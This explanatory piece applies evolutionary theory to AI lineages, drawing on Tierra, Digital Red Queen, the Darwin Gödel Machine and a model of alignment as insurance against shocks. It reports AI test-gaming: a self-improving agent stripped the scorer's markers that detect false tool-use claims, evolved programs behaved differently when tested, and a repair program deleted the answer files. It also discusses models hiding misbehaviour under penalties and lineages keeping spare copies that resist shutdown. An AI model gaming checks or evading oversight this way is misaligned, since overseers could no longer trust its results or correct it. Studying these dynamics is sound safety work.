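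Selection cannot always keep up with errors. Ray's *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes two populations that died out after long runs in Tierra, his digital world. Shortly before, their most common programs had grown from about 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400, while the error rate per instruction stayed the same. Ray generally set that rate at one error for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At that rate, a program of 80 instructions copies itself perfectly more than nine times in ten, but one of 1,000 instructions averages between 0.4 and 1 error per copy. Ray suspected that hardly any program could still produce accurate offspring, in which case any advantage the longer programs had over their rivals could not save the population.

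How much this matters for AI depends on what people copy. Model weights can be copied exactly, so a lineage of them gains nothing by tolerating errors. In the simulated markets of Pilgrim and colleagues, however, a language model rewrote the prompt for each new agent, so every copy was mutated. Survival of the flattest implies that prompts whose effect survives rewriting should become more common in such a population. One late prompt in the market that charged for tokens included "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation", which would still keep an agent's answers brief if a rewrite dropped one of the three phrases. This fits the prediction, but Pilgrim and colleagues did not measure how well different prompts withstood rewriting.

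### Parasites and defences

Ray began each run of Tierra with one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, in a memory that held 60,000 instructions. Once the memory was nearly full, the system started deleting programs to make space for new ones.

Parasites usually appeared early in a run. One kind arose when a single mutation turned a marker in the middle of the ancestor into the marker for its end. The mutant measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, leaving out the copying routine. Tierra stopped programs from overwriting one another but let them run one another's code, so the short program used its neighbours' copying routine. It could reproduce faster because it had less to copy.

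The parasites could not replace their hosts. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach and died, which let the hosts recover. Some hosts also evolved resistance. Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two hosts of a resistant 79-instruction type, and the parasite's line soon died out. Hosts of this length dominated some populations for long periods while parasites repeatedly failed to invade. Eventually a 51-instruction descendant of the original parasite overcame the resistance, although 14 other parasites of the same length could not. Ray (1996), in *immunity*, describes the advantage alternating between hosts and parasites as each countered the other's latest change.

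Other hosts evolved a stronger defence, capturing the processor of a parasite that ran their copying routine and using it to copy themselves. These "hyper-parasites" drove the parasites to extinction and took over the population. Among the close relatives that remained, programs evolved that could reproduce only beside others of their kind. They were 24% smaller than the ancestor but relied on neighbours passing control back and forth. Eliminating the parasites had thus made the population vulnerable to cheats, programs of only 27 instructions that slipped in between neighbours and seized control as it passed.

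Parasites could, however, make a population more varied. Ray switched off mutation and put 20 sizes of host into one memory. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he repeated the run with one type of parasite added, 16 sizes survived, counting the parasite. Ecologists see something similar when a predator holds down a dominant species and leaves room for others. Ray's result is a single comparison, but it suggests that an opponent can help preserve variants that a population may need later.

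### Robustness against new opponents

Ray did not expect computer viruses or the programs in Core War ever to evolve. In Core War, a game from 1984, players write short programs called warriors that try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. Ray had given Tierra a special language partly because random changes so easily break ordinary machine code. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write the changes. Their software chose which warriors to keep, so the warriors did not evolve freely as Ray's programs did.

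Kumar and colleagues began by evolving a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. For 96.3% of the human-written warriors, at least one evolved warrior could win or tie. But a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% of them on average, so competition against a fixed opponent had produced brittle specialists.

The researchers then changed the opponents over time. Starting from each of 96 human-written warriors, the software evolved one warrior to beat it, then another to beat both, and so on. In the full version, each new warrior faced all the earlier ones. The paper's title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

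This robustness carried over to unseen opponents. Kumar and colleagues tested the warriors against 317 human ones, and the average share they beat or tied with rose over the rounds. One strong warrior beat 80% of the human ones outright. However, the human warriors could not adapt in return, and they played by the same rules as the opponents in training. A warrior that does well against all of them might still fail if the rules changed.

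Warriors improved more steadily when they also faced older champions. When each warrior had to beat only the previous champion, the champions often formed loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Making each warrior face the last ten champions reduced the number of these loops by 77%. A company that tests its spam filter only against this month's spam could end up in a similar loop, with spammers returning to old tricks that the filter no longer recognises.

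Warriors from the 96 separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed just as varied. The trend was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs. If competing AI systems converged in the same way, having many different systems would give less protection than it seemed to. Varied code protects a population against a bug in one version, but it does little against an opponent that can beat a strategy all its members share.

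### Shocks

A fault at a cloud provider, a new law or a jump in the price of computing can hit every copy of an AI system at once. The best variant in a normal generation may then be a poor bet in the long run, because growth multiplies. If a variant grows by the factors g₁, g₂ and so on up to gₜ, its final number is its starting number times the product of all of them. Its long-run growth per generation is therefore the geometric mean:

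(g₁ × g₂ × … × gₜ)^(1/t)

A bad generation lowers the geometric mean more than it lowers the ordinary average. A variant that doubles in one generation and halves in the next is back where it started, even though the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25.

Suppose that variant A doubles in a normal generation but shrinks to a tenth of its size in a shock, which comes every fifth generation. Variant B always grows by a factor of 1.2. A's average growth factor is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 0.1) ÷ 5 = 1.62, well above B's 1.2. But A's compound growth factor is (2⁴ × 0.1)^(1/5), or about 1.10 per generation, so B outgrows A over the long run.

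| Generation | Copies of A | Copies of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 207 |
| 5 (shock) | 160 | 249 |
| 10 (shock) | 256 | 619 |
| 50 (shock) | about 11,000 | about 910,000 |

After four generations, A outnumbers B by nearly eight to one, so anyone comparing them at that point would keep A. B outgrows A in the long run only if shocks hit more than about 17% of generations. If shocks hit one generation in ten, A's long-run growth factor would be 1.48 per generation, and A would outgrow B.

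B also has to survive until the shock comes. Suppose A and B each start with half of a population whose total size stays fixed. After ten calm generations, B's share has fallen to 0.6%. In a population of 20 agents, that is about a tenth of an agent on average, so B has probably disappeared. Competition would then have removed the variant best able to survive the next shock.

The geometric mean applies to shocks that hit all of a variant's copies together. If a shock instead hit only a random fifth of A's copies each generation, a large population of A would grow by a factor of 1.62 each time and easily beat B. A lineage can therefore become more persistent by running on several companies' machines, even if no individual copy becomes sturdier. Spreading out does not help against a fault in the weights, since every copy has it, and a single shock that leaves no copies ends the lineage however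 fast it grew before.

### Adapting to change

A population can also survive new conditions by changing quickly. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that AI systems could inherit what earlier versions learned and also improve by design rather than by random mutation. They can also borrow whole components. A programmer can move a search tool from one agent to another in an afternoon, whereas an animal cannot acquire a working eye from another species. Some borrowing happened even in Tierra, where copying errors by parasites moved pieces of code between programs and created new variants without Ray's artificial mutations.

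The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses inheritance of this kind. It began with one simple coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At each step, the program picks an agent from its archive. That agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Agents with high scores or few offspring are more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

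The archive grew for 80 steps, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench. The best agent in that run solved 50% of the sampled tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. A separate run on Polyglot raised the score on the full benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing parts of a file, and began making several attempts at a problem and picking the best.

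Keeping the archive produced better results. In a comparison without one, each new agent came from the most recent working version, so a bad change made later improvement harder. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents. A contest that accepted only improvements would have ended that line at the first of them.

The improvements survived some changes of conditions. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice as much as the first agent. The gain was smaller for the best agent from the Polyglot run, which scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the first agent. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the model inside the agents. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23% and 33%. An agent can therefore keep much of what its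 lineage has gained when its model is replaced. All these tests involved coding, so they don't show that the improvements would carry over to a different kind of work.

Agents can also adapt to a test by cheating. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the method to try to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score without solving the problem, by removing the markers that the scoring program needed to detect false claims. The researchers found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the coding runs. But they warn that if a benchmark leaves out something people care about, such as safety, this kind of loop could amplify the resulting misalignment over successive generations. The archive offers some protection because it records every change, so people can trace where a fault began.

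The Darwin Gödel Machine selects for adaptability only indirectly, through scores on coding tests. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that measures how productive an agent's whole line of descent is. This tests adaptability more directly, because the ability to produce useful variants brings benefits only in later generations.

In the original system, the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive. Some later systems, such as Hyperagents, let agents edit the procedure that modifies them, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes. These systems may adapt to a wider range of problems, but people make fewer of the decisions about how the agents change.

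### How selection removes variety

Zhang's archive is designed to preserve variety, and so is the software behind Digital Red Queen. Within each round, the software sorted warriors by how much memory they used and how many processes they started, and made each one compete only with warriors of its own type. When Kumar and colleagues removed this protection, the software found worse warriors, especially in later rounds.

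An ordinary market has no such protection, and neither did the markets that Pilgrim and colleagues studied. The researchers traced the agents in each final population back to the 20 founders. In the market that charged for tokens, an average of 1.3 founding lineages survived, and the largest accounted for 93% of the agents. In 8 of the 10 runs, every agent descended from a single founder. Under random removal, which replaced agents at almost the same rate, 6.7 lineages survived, and the largest accounted for 32% of the agents. The market with fines for errors replaced far fewer agents than either, but still kept only 5.1 lineages, with 47% of agents in the largest.

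Losing variety can make a population slower to respond to the next change. In Lande and Arnold's equation, if heritable variance falls to zero, selection has no effect until copying errors create new differences. Suppose the market that charges agents for tokens began to fine them for errors instead. A population that still had a few careful agents that show their working could recover by copying them, but if every agent had lost the instruction to do so, the population could not recover until a rewrite happened to restore it.

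The wait might be short, since under random removal Pilgrim and colleagues' agents tended, if anything, to become more careful, though the payment rule never changed during a run. The lineage counts also measure ancestry, not behaviour, so two descendants of one founder may behave quite differently after many rewrites. But all 20 founders came from the same starting prompt and ran on the same model, so even the populations with the most lineages were not very diverse. Changing the payment rule halfway through a run would show how much the lost lineages mattered.

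Competition does not always reduce variety. Much depends on whether a variant does worse as it becomes common. In Tierra, a common host gave Ray's parasites more chances to reproduce, which made it easier for rarer types to persist. In the token market, being copied did not put a prompt at a disadvantage, so one lineage could spread through the whole population.

### When doing the job and surviving part ways

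In Core War, task robustness and persistence are almost the same, because a warrior's task is to survive. Warriors that started many processes tended to do best, since an opponent had to stop every process to win.

Competition makes AI systems that work for people more robust only if poor work gets a system removed. Suppose a company's customers check its accounting agent every month and leave when they find mistakes. Competition between such agents should favour those that keep working well, at least in the conditions the customers have checked. Those agents could still fail in a financial crisis that none of them has faced.

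A system can also persist without doing its job, as the silent calculators did. Tierra's parasites lost their ancestor's only ability, copying itself unaided, and thrived by using their neighbours' code to copy themselves. Conversely, variant A in the shocks example might do better work than B in every normal generation and still lose most of its copies in a single bad one.

Ray worried that programs evolving in real machine code might turn into viruses or worms, which could be hard to eradicate because their code would keep changing. This was part of the reason he ran Tierra on a simulated computer, where the programs were only data. Spare copies on different machines protect a lineage from accidents, but also from a person who wants to shut it down. A well-run database also has backups in several places, but its owner can delete them all because someone keeps a list of where they are.

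## Can it pay an AI lineage to serve people?

Samuel Butler thought machines would treat people kindly because they could not reproduce without us. Lo and Zhao modelled this idea mathematically in a preprint of November 2026 and found that dependence alone is not enough to make machines kind. An AI lineage may need people for electricity, chips and repairs, yet gain no advantage over its rivals by helping them. Selection favours helpful lineages only if people treat them better than the rest, and even then the level of help it favours may be very low.

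### Two actions and a shock

Lo and Zhao, of MIT's Laboratory for Financial Engineering, use the financial term "systematic risk" for shocks that hit every copy in a lineage together. Such a shock could stop very many systems. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem.

The individuals in the model are AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power running one copy of an AI model. Instances that inherit the same policy form a lineage, such as one developer's family of AI models. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which Lo and Zhao put at three months to a year.

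In each generation, an instance takes one of two actions. The aligned action uses a fraction *c* of the instance's resources to serve people, for example by doing public health work or maintaining infrastructure. The self-directed action uses all of the instance's resources to make more copies. Those resources include the revenue an instance earns, so a self-directed system can still have paying customers. A lineage passes on its aligned share *f*, the probability that any one of its instances takes the aligned action.

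With probability *p*, a generation brings a shock, and instances then leave copies only through repair. Self-repair gives every instance *a* copies, and people give *h* more to each instance they choose to restore. They restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. Lo and Zhao call *s* targeting accuracy. At 0.5 people restore systems at random, and at 1 they restore only the ones that helped. If *m* is the number of copies a self-directed instance leaves in a normal generation, the averages are:

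| Action | Copies after a shock | Copies in a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | *a* + *sh* | *m*(1 − *c*) |
| Self-directed | *a* + (1 − *s*)*h* | *m* |

### Why helping everyone does not pay

Suppose two lineages start at the same size and one of them uses 5% of its resources to help people. The help makes people richer, and they build enough data centres for every lineage to grow 10% faster. The helpful lineage then grows by a factor of 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045, while the other grows by a factor of 1.1. Both do better than they would have without the help, but the helpful lineage's share of the population falls from 50% to 48.7% after one generation and to about 7% after fifty.

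A larger benefit would not change this. If the help made every lineage grow ten times as fast, the helpful one would still leave 5% fewer copies than its rival, because the benefit multiplies both lineages' growth by the same number. Lo and Zhao prove more generally that when people restore systems at random, selection favours no alignment at all, however much the AI population as a whole depends on people.

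### Help as insurance

People can change this by choosing which instances to restore. The table shows each lineage's size relative to one that never helps, after 49 normal generations followed by one shock. It assumes a shock probability of 0.02, an alignment penalty of 0.05, perfect targeting and no self-repair, and that each restored instance leaves one copy.

| Aligned share | Size before the shock | Fraction restored | Size after the shock |
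|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 10% | 0.08 |
| 40% | 0.37 | 40% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.08 | 100% | 0.08 |

The lineage that never helps is the largest for 49 generations and then disappears in the shock. The one that always helps loses nothing in the shock, but it gives up so much growth for that protection that it ends up about half the size of the lineage at 40%. Compound growth also explains why the fast-growing variant did badly in the earlier example of shocks.

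In this simple case, 40% is the best share. The long-run growth rate, leaving out terms that do not depend on *f*, is

*p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *cf*)

Setting its derivative to zero gives *p*/*f* = (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *cf*), which simplifies to *f* = *p*/*c*, or 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.40. The share rises when shocks are more frequent or when helping takes less from the lineage. Under selection, the other 60% of instances in this lineage still do nothing for people beyond their ordinary paid work.

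### Theorem 1

Lo and Zhao's first theorem covers imperfect targeting, self-repair and rewards in normal times. Let *r* = 2*s* − 1, which is how much more likely people are to restore an aligned instance than a self-directed one. Let *B* be a reward that people give in normal generations, with the same targeting accuracy, as a fraction of an instance's normal output. If *s* is above 0.5 and *rB* is less than *c*, the share that selection favours is

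*f*\* = *p*[1 + (1 − *s*)*B*]/(*c* − *rB*) − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*a*/*h*)/*r*

or the nearest possible share if this comes out below 0 or above 1. Lo and Zhao call the three terms hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge is the value of alignment as insurance. Leakage is what the lineage loses as a reason to help because people sometimes restore systems that did not help them. Substitution is the same loss from self-repair, which protects a lineage whether it helps or not.

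Without rewards, *B* is zero and the hedge is simply *p*/*c*. At the same shock probability and cost as before, the formula gives:

| Targeting accuracy | Self-repair relative to human repair | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Favoured aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The share reaches zero well before people become useless to the lineage. With no self-repair, it reaches zero when targeting accuracy falls to about 78%. With 90% accuracy, it reaches zero when self-repair rises to about 23% of human repair capacity, and above 41% it is zero even with perfect targeting. Past these points, people may still restore many AI systems, but a lineage loses more than it gains by helping them.

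An accuracy of 90% is also harder to reach than it sounds, because it depends on both how often people try to restore aligned systems and how well they can identify them. If an institution tries to restore the systems it considers aligned 90% of the time but misjudges one system in ten, its effective accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and the favoured share drops from 28% to about 12%.

Rewards in normal times work much better than repairs after a disaster. Selection favours full alignment whenever

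*r* × *B* ≥ *c*

which has the form of Hamilton's rule. Hendrycks used that rule to argue that AI systems would not help people, since they are not our relatives, but here accurate targeting takes the place of kinship. At 90% accuracy, a reward of 6.25% of normal output is enough to cover a 5% cost. This does not require frequent shocks, though the model leaves out what the rewards would cost people. Punishment is less dependable, since harsh penalties in the same model can favour systems that only appear aligned.

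### How the advantage erodes

A lineage can protect itself in ways other than helping people, such as devoting part of its output to spare copies at several companies or to software that detects faults and restarts failed instances. If each restored instance leaves one copy and targeting is 90% accurate, each unit of output devoted to alignment brings *r*/*c* = 16 extra units of repair after a shock. Once a unit devoted to self-repair brings more than 16, selection favours lineages that put all their protective effort into self-repair. The aligned share then drops straight to zero, even though the lineage still gives up output to protect itself.

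Alignment can also disappear without any improvement in technology, because the available human help may be divided among more systems. Suppose self-repair is 10% of human repair capacity per instance, which gives an aligned share of 15.5% at 90% accuracy. If the AI population doubles and the total amount of human help stays the same, self-repair becomes 20% of human capacity per instance and the aligned share falls to 3%. The share reaches zero when the population is about 2.3 times its original size. Lo and Zhao show that the loss is permanent if the AI population can keep growing without people. If it can't, shocks keep reducing the population, and alignment can return.

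How far this applies depends on the kind of help. Engineers' time and spare chips run out as more systems need them, but one software patch can repair every copy of a model. Lo and Zhao themselves assume the latter elsewhere in the preprint. Dilution is therefore more likely after a power failure or hardware shortage than after a fault in shared weights.

People may also stop checking which AI systems have been helpful, because checking takes effort and those who never check benefit too. Lo and Zhao model this with vigilant people, who put effort into targeting their help, and indiscriminate people, who restore systems at random. In the running example, if vigilant people are 90% accurate, they must make up more than about 69% of the population for selection to favour any alignment, even without self-repair. But when everyone benefits equally, vigilant people leave fewer descendants, and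 vigilance eventually dies out.

If vigilant people keep some of the benefit for themselves, the outcome depends on how many of them there are at the start. If there are more than a critical number, their checking produces enough alignment to be worth the effort, and more people become vigilant. Otherwise, checking isn't worth the effort and declines further. A faster rise of AI can help, because it makes the benefits of alignment matter more before vigilance has died out.

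In the model, vigilance passes from parents to children and spreads through births, which would take centuries. Real free-riding could spread much faster, since a customer can stop reading safety reports at any time. But people can also fund a public inspectorate through taxes, so that nobody saves money by being careless. The free-rider problem is a good reason to create an inspectorate, but it is weaker evidence that vigilance must disappear.

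### When some alignment is too little

Selection favours the share that helps the lineage grow, which may be less than people need. In the second half of the model, the human population has its own growth rate, to which aligned activity adds and from which self-directed activity subtracts. Both effects become stronger as AI systems outnumber people. If their strength has no upper limit, people need an aligned share above

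harm ÷ (benefit + harm)

where both are per unit of activity. If a unit of self-directed activity does as much harm as a unit of aligned activity does good, the required share is 50%, and none of the three shares in the last table is high enough. If the benefit is twice the harm, the requirement falls to a third, which 40% meets and 28% does not.

Below the required share, the outcome depends on whether AI systems can repair themselves. If they cannot, a shrinking human population can repair fewer of them, so shocks cut the AI population more deeply and it does less harm. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population cannot dwindle to nothing in that case. In a simulation with 80% targeting accuracy, the human population declined, the AI population collapsed, people recovered, and the AI population then began growing again. Butler was partly right, because AI systems' complete dependence on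 people protects people even when the systems help them too little. The proof does not establish how far the human population might fall first.

This protection disappears if AI systems can outgrow people without human help. In the model, the human population then falls towards zero if the aligned share stays below the requirement.

The result can also depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran simulations in which a larger human population had more capacity to repair AI systems, which raised the aligned share and helped people grow further. Shocks came in one AI generation in ten, alignment used 20% of resources, and targeting was 98% accurate. People needed an aligned share of 32%, but the share started below that. They were safe if they grew numerous enough to raise it above 32% before the AI population became large enough to make them shrink.

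In one run, five shocks hit during the first human generation. They held back the AI population, the aligned share passed 32% in generation 4, and people multiplied from then on. Another run had the same settings and starting populations but only one early shock. The AI population grew too quickly, human numbers fell, and the aligned share dropped to zero. Across 1,000 sequences of shocks, the share passed 32% within ten human generations in 52% of cases. In the other cases it had not yet passed 32% by then, but people had not necessarily died out. The 52% applies only to this set of invented numbers and is not a forecast.

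### Testing the assumptions

The 40% result depends on instances that fail together but act separately. This combination is unlikely, because copies that share weights are likely to behave alike for the same reason that they share faults. Lo and Zhao also analyse the opposite extreme, in which all the instances of a lineage take the same action in each generation. The lineage then cannot hedge by having only some of its instances help, and selection favours either full alignment or none, except in exact ties.

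In the running example with no self-repair, this means full alignment wins when targeting accuracy is above about 92.5%, and no alignment wins below it. At 90%, a lineage whose copies act together loses its entire 28% aligned share, and at 95% it becomes fully aligned. Real systems probably fall between the extremes, since copies of a model given different jobs by different customers will not all do the same thing.

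Restoration is another weak point. In the model, people restore systems that served people in general, but after an outage a company will usually restore whatever earns it the most money. An agent that commits fraud for its owner might be restored first. Targeting accuracy is meant to include such failures, but it reduces the motives of companies, governments and customers to one number. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that selection through organisations could work differently.

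They also describe the effect of AI on human population growth without explaining why it occurs. Self-directed activity lowers growth by assumption, whether the systems take electricity from hospitals or sell video games. Human birth rates depend on many things besides available resources, so the results about survival are less reliable than those about which AI lineages spread.

Most of the population results assume that AI behaviour moves immediately to the favoured share. Selection may be extremely slow near that point, because lineages with aligned shares of 30% and 40% grow at almost the same rate in the running example. If the 40% lineage started at a hundredth of the size of the 30% lineage, Lo and Zhao's formula implies that it would take at least 6,000 AI generations on average to catch up. That is about 1,500 years even with a new generation every three months. The model is a better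 guide to which lineages a shock would eliminate than to the precise share that would prevail this century.

Nobody can yet measure the main parameters. A shock probability of 0.02 means one shock every 12 to 50 years, depending on the length of a generation, but there is no record of failures that destroyed every AI instance people did not restore. To test how much the parameter values matter, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations from broad ranges, with no self-repair and no rewards. The favoured share exceeded the required share in only 2.4% of them. More frequent shocks, better targeting, less burdensome alignment and a lower required share each raised this figure to between 5.5% and 20.1%, and all four together raised it to 99.7%. A reward of 20% of normal output alone raised it from 2.4% to 36.4%. These percentages measure how demanding the conditions are within the chosen ranges,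 not the odds of human survival.

The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Lo and Zhao disclose that they used ChatGPT and Claude to check and extend the model, derive several results and prepare drafts. They say the idea and framework were their own, and that they reviewed and edited the text and take full responsibility for it. Readers can check the central formula themselves, because the simple case takes only a few lines of calculus. The theorems about the long-run fate of the two populations have longer proofs and would benefit more from independent checking.

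### Could people and AI reproduce together?

Lo and Zhao treat people and AI as two populations that reproduce separately, so one can grow at the other's expense. Some biologists have considered a closer arrangement, like the one that began complex cells, in which two microbes formed a partnership and their descendants came to reproduce as one. Biologists call this a transition in individuality, because selection starts to act on the whole partnership.

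Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, described how people could make natural selection act on humans and AI as a pair. If the law required everyone to have a personal AI device and to pass a copy of its contents to their children, families would differ in their combination of people and AI, children would inherit the combination, and some combinations would leave more descendants than others. The pair would then meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection.

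This would solve the problem of shared benefits. An AI system that helped its family thrive would spread with that family, while systems in other families gained nothing. A system that harmed its family would be less likely to be copied.

Rainey supports the idea with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green. Researchers grew them together in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start the next 60. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells closest to an equal mixture, both strains survived. Selection on a partnership can therefore restrain a partner that would otherwise take over. But the researchers imposed that selection throughout, and Rainey relies on mathematical models to claim that the partners would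 eventually evolve to stay together without it.

AI systems today spread differently from the inherited devices. A developer can copy one model to millions of unrelated customers, and the model's success hardly depends on how many children those customers have. Lo and Zhao estimate that 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation, so selection could act on AI systems many times before a parent passed anything on. A law that allowed copying only from parent to child would have to stop nearly all of today's copying. Rainey also worries that a state or religious group could use compulsory inheritance to spread algorithms that serve its own goals.

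Rainey and Hochberg broadened the proposal in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), an opinion article arguing that growing interdependence could make people and AI a single unit of selection. In the future they imagine, people would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would be the hub for information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). As early signs, they point to AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, and to people's reliance on AI for memory and decisions.

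This kind of dependence is much weaker than a shared reproductive fate. A driver may be lost without satellite navigation, but the navigation system does not pass from parent to child. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, similarly classes current language models as persistent systems that can change how selection acts on people but do not reproduce with them. For people and AI to form a true joint individual, AI lineages would have to reproduce and become tied to people, or children would have to reliably inherit AI.

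Shi (2026) adds in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that even a shared reproductive fate would not make people and AI a single mind. A single mind would require memories and other representations that both partners maintain and revise over time, and Shi says nobody has established these in any present system.

Businesses might come closer to joint reproduction than families do. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey imagines an AI system that stores all of a company's routines, knowledge and training methods. Someone could copy the system to a new site, where it would recruit staff and produce a company much like the original. Competition could then favour the combinations of people and AI that copied themselves most reliably. Employees who complied with the system's decisions would be more likely to keep their jobs, so such partnerships could select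 for docility in people.

Lo and Zhao show how people could lose out when their fate is separate from AI's, but linking the two would not necessarily leave people in charge. When two microbes merged to form the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which directs the whole, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they created their partner. Hochberg is less worried, and told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since in many earlier transitions the parts lost their autonomy and formed more stable kinds of organisation. Such a stable partnership could keep both people and AI in existence for a very long time while ending people's ability to decide which AI systems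 run.

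## Do stricter tests and removals produce compliant AI systems?

People influence which traits spread among AI systems when they decide which systems to keep. A test that removes misbehaving systems leaves the well-behaved ones and any misbehaving ones it missed. If developers build on the survivors, both kinds multiply. Stricter testing makes a population more compliant only if it favours well-behaved systems over those that misbehave undetected.

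### What survives a pesticide

Farmers face this problem with pesticides. Most pesticides are new synthetic compounds, yet Hawkins, Bass and colleagues (2018) report in *The evolutionary origins of pesticide resistance* that pests often evolve resistance soon after one comes into use. The pesticide kills nearly all the susceptible pests, so the few resistant ones produce a larger share of the next generation. Antibiotics favour resistant bacteria in the same way.

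The arithmetic is the same for insects, bacteria and copies of an unwanted program. Suppose there are a million copies and 1 in 10,000 is resistant. Each round removes 99.9% of the ordinary copies and half of the resistant ones, and the survivors then multiply back to a million.

| Round | Ordinary copies before | Resistant copies before | Share of all copies removed | Resistant share of survivors |
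|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999,900 | 100 | 99.9% | 5% |
| 2 | 952,000 | 48,000 | 97.5% | 96% |
| 3 | 38,000 | 962,000 | 52% | 99.99% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of resistant to ordinary copies by 0.5 ÷ 0.001 = 500, even though the first two rounds look successful if judged only by the share removed. If removal caught only 90% of ordinary copies and still half of the resistant ones, the ratio would grow fivefold per round, and resistant copies would need six rounds instead of two to become the majority. Extra strictness speeds up resistance if it affects only copies that were already easy to catch. If it affected both types equally, the mix would not change.

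Weak removal also selects for resistance, so it is not a safe alternative. *Evolved polygenic herbicide resistance in Lolium rigidum by low-dose herbicide selection* discusses an experiment in which a susceptible ryegrass population became highly resistant after three generations of herbicide doses below the recommended level. The low doses probably let slightly resistant plants survive and combine their genes.

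Resistance can come from variants that already exist or from new mutations, and Hawkins and colleagues explain that existing variants usually allow a faster response. *DNA Analysis of Herbarium Specimens of the Grass Weed Alopecurus myosuroides* reports a herbicide-resistance mutation in a weed specimen that predates the discovery of herbicides. Similarly, some AI systems might be able to pass a safety test for the wrong reasons before anyone designs the test. If no such system existed, resistance could not spread until one arose.

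This applies to AI only if whatever helps a system survive removal passes to its copies. A million instances with identical weights, prompts, memories and code contain no resistant minority. If a removal misses a few because their server was offline, their copies will be no harder to remove. But a tendency to behave well only when tested could spread if it came from a difference in the weights, prompt, stored memory or agent code.

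For removals to breed resistance, new copies must also come from the survivors. Like the farmer, a company meets this condition when it builds replacements from the agents that passed the last round. If it makes every replacement from the same master copy instead, it won't breed resistance, no matter how many rounds it runs.

### Playing dead

A system can evade a test without intelligence or intent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. One came from Charles Ofria, who was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. The organisms could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks, and Ofria wanted to remove this advantage so he could study mutation tolerance separately.

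Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates stayed level for a while, as he had intended, and then began to rise. He discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly outside it.

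Ofria next gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then benefit from the tasks. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

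The story shows that selection can produce evasion but is weak evidence of how often it does, because Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for a collection about surprises. Ofria eventually succeeded when he stopped relying on a separate test and watched the organisms in their normal environment, where he could see and delete every one of them.

Other researchers in the collection had similar trouble with GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software. Given a program that sometimes sorted numbers wrongly, GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. This passed the tests because nothing in an empty list is out of order. In another experiment, one candidate repair deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring program then gave every candidate full marks. In both cases, the researchers eventually obtained working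 repairs by changing the tests or forbidding certain actions. Language models can respond to pressure in a similar way. Lo and Zhao cite research in which strong penalties for visible misbehaviour led models to hide it.

Farmers' weeding and sorting have produced both weeds that merely look like crops and weeds with traits that farmers want. According to *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science*, farming practices such as hand weeding have selected for barnyard grass that closely resembles rice. Rye also began as a weed, growing among wheat and barley, but sorting favoured rye with larger seeds that stayed on the stalk, which helped make it a crop in its own right. A test is more likely to produce compliance if the trait it selects for is harder to fake than to have.

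### When harsher penalties backfire

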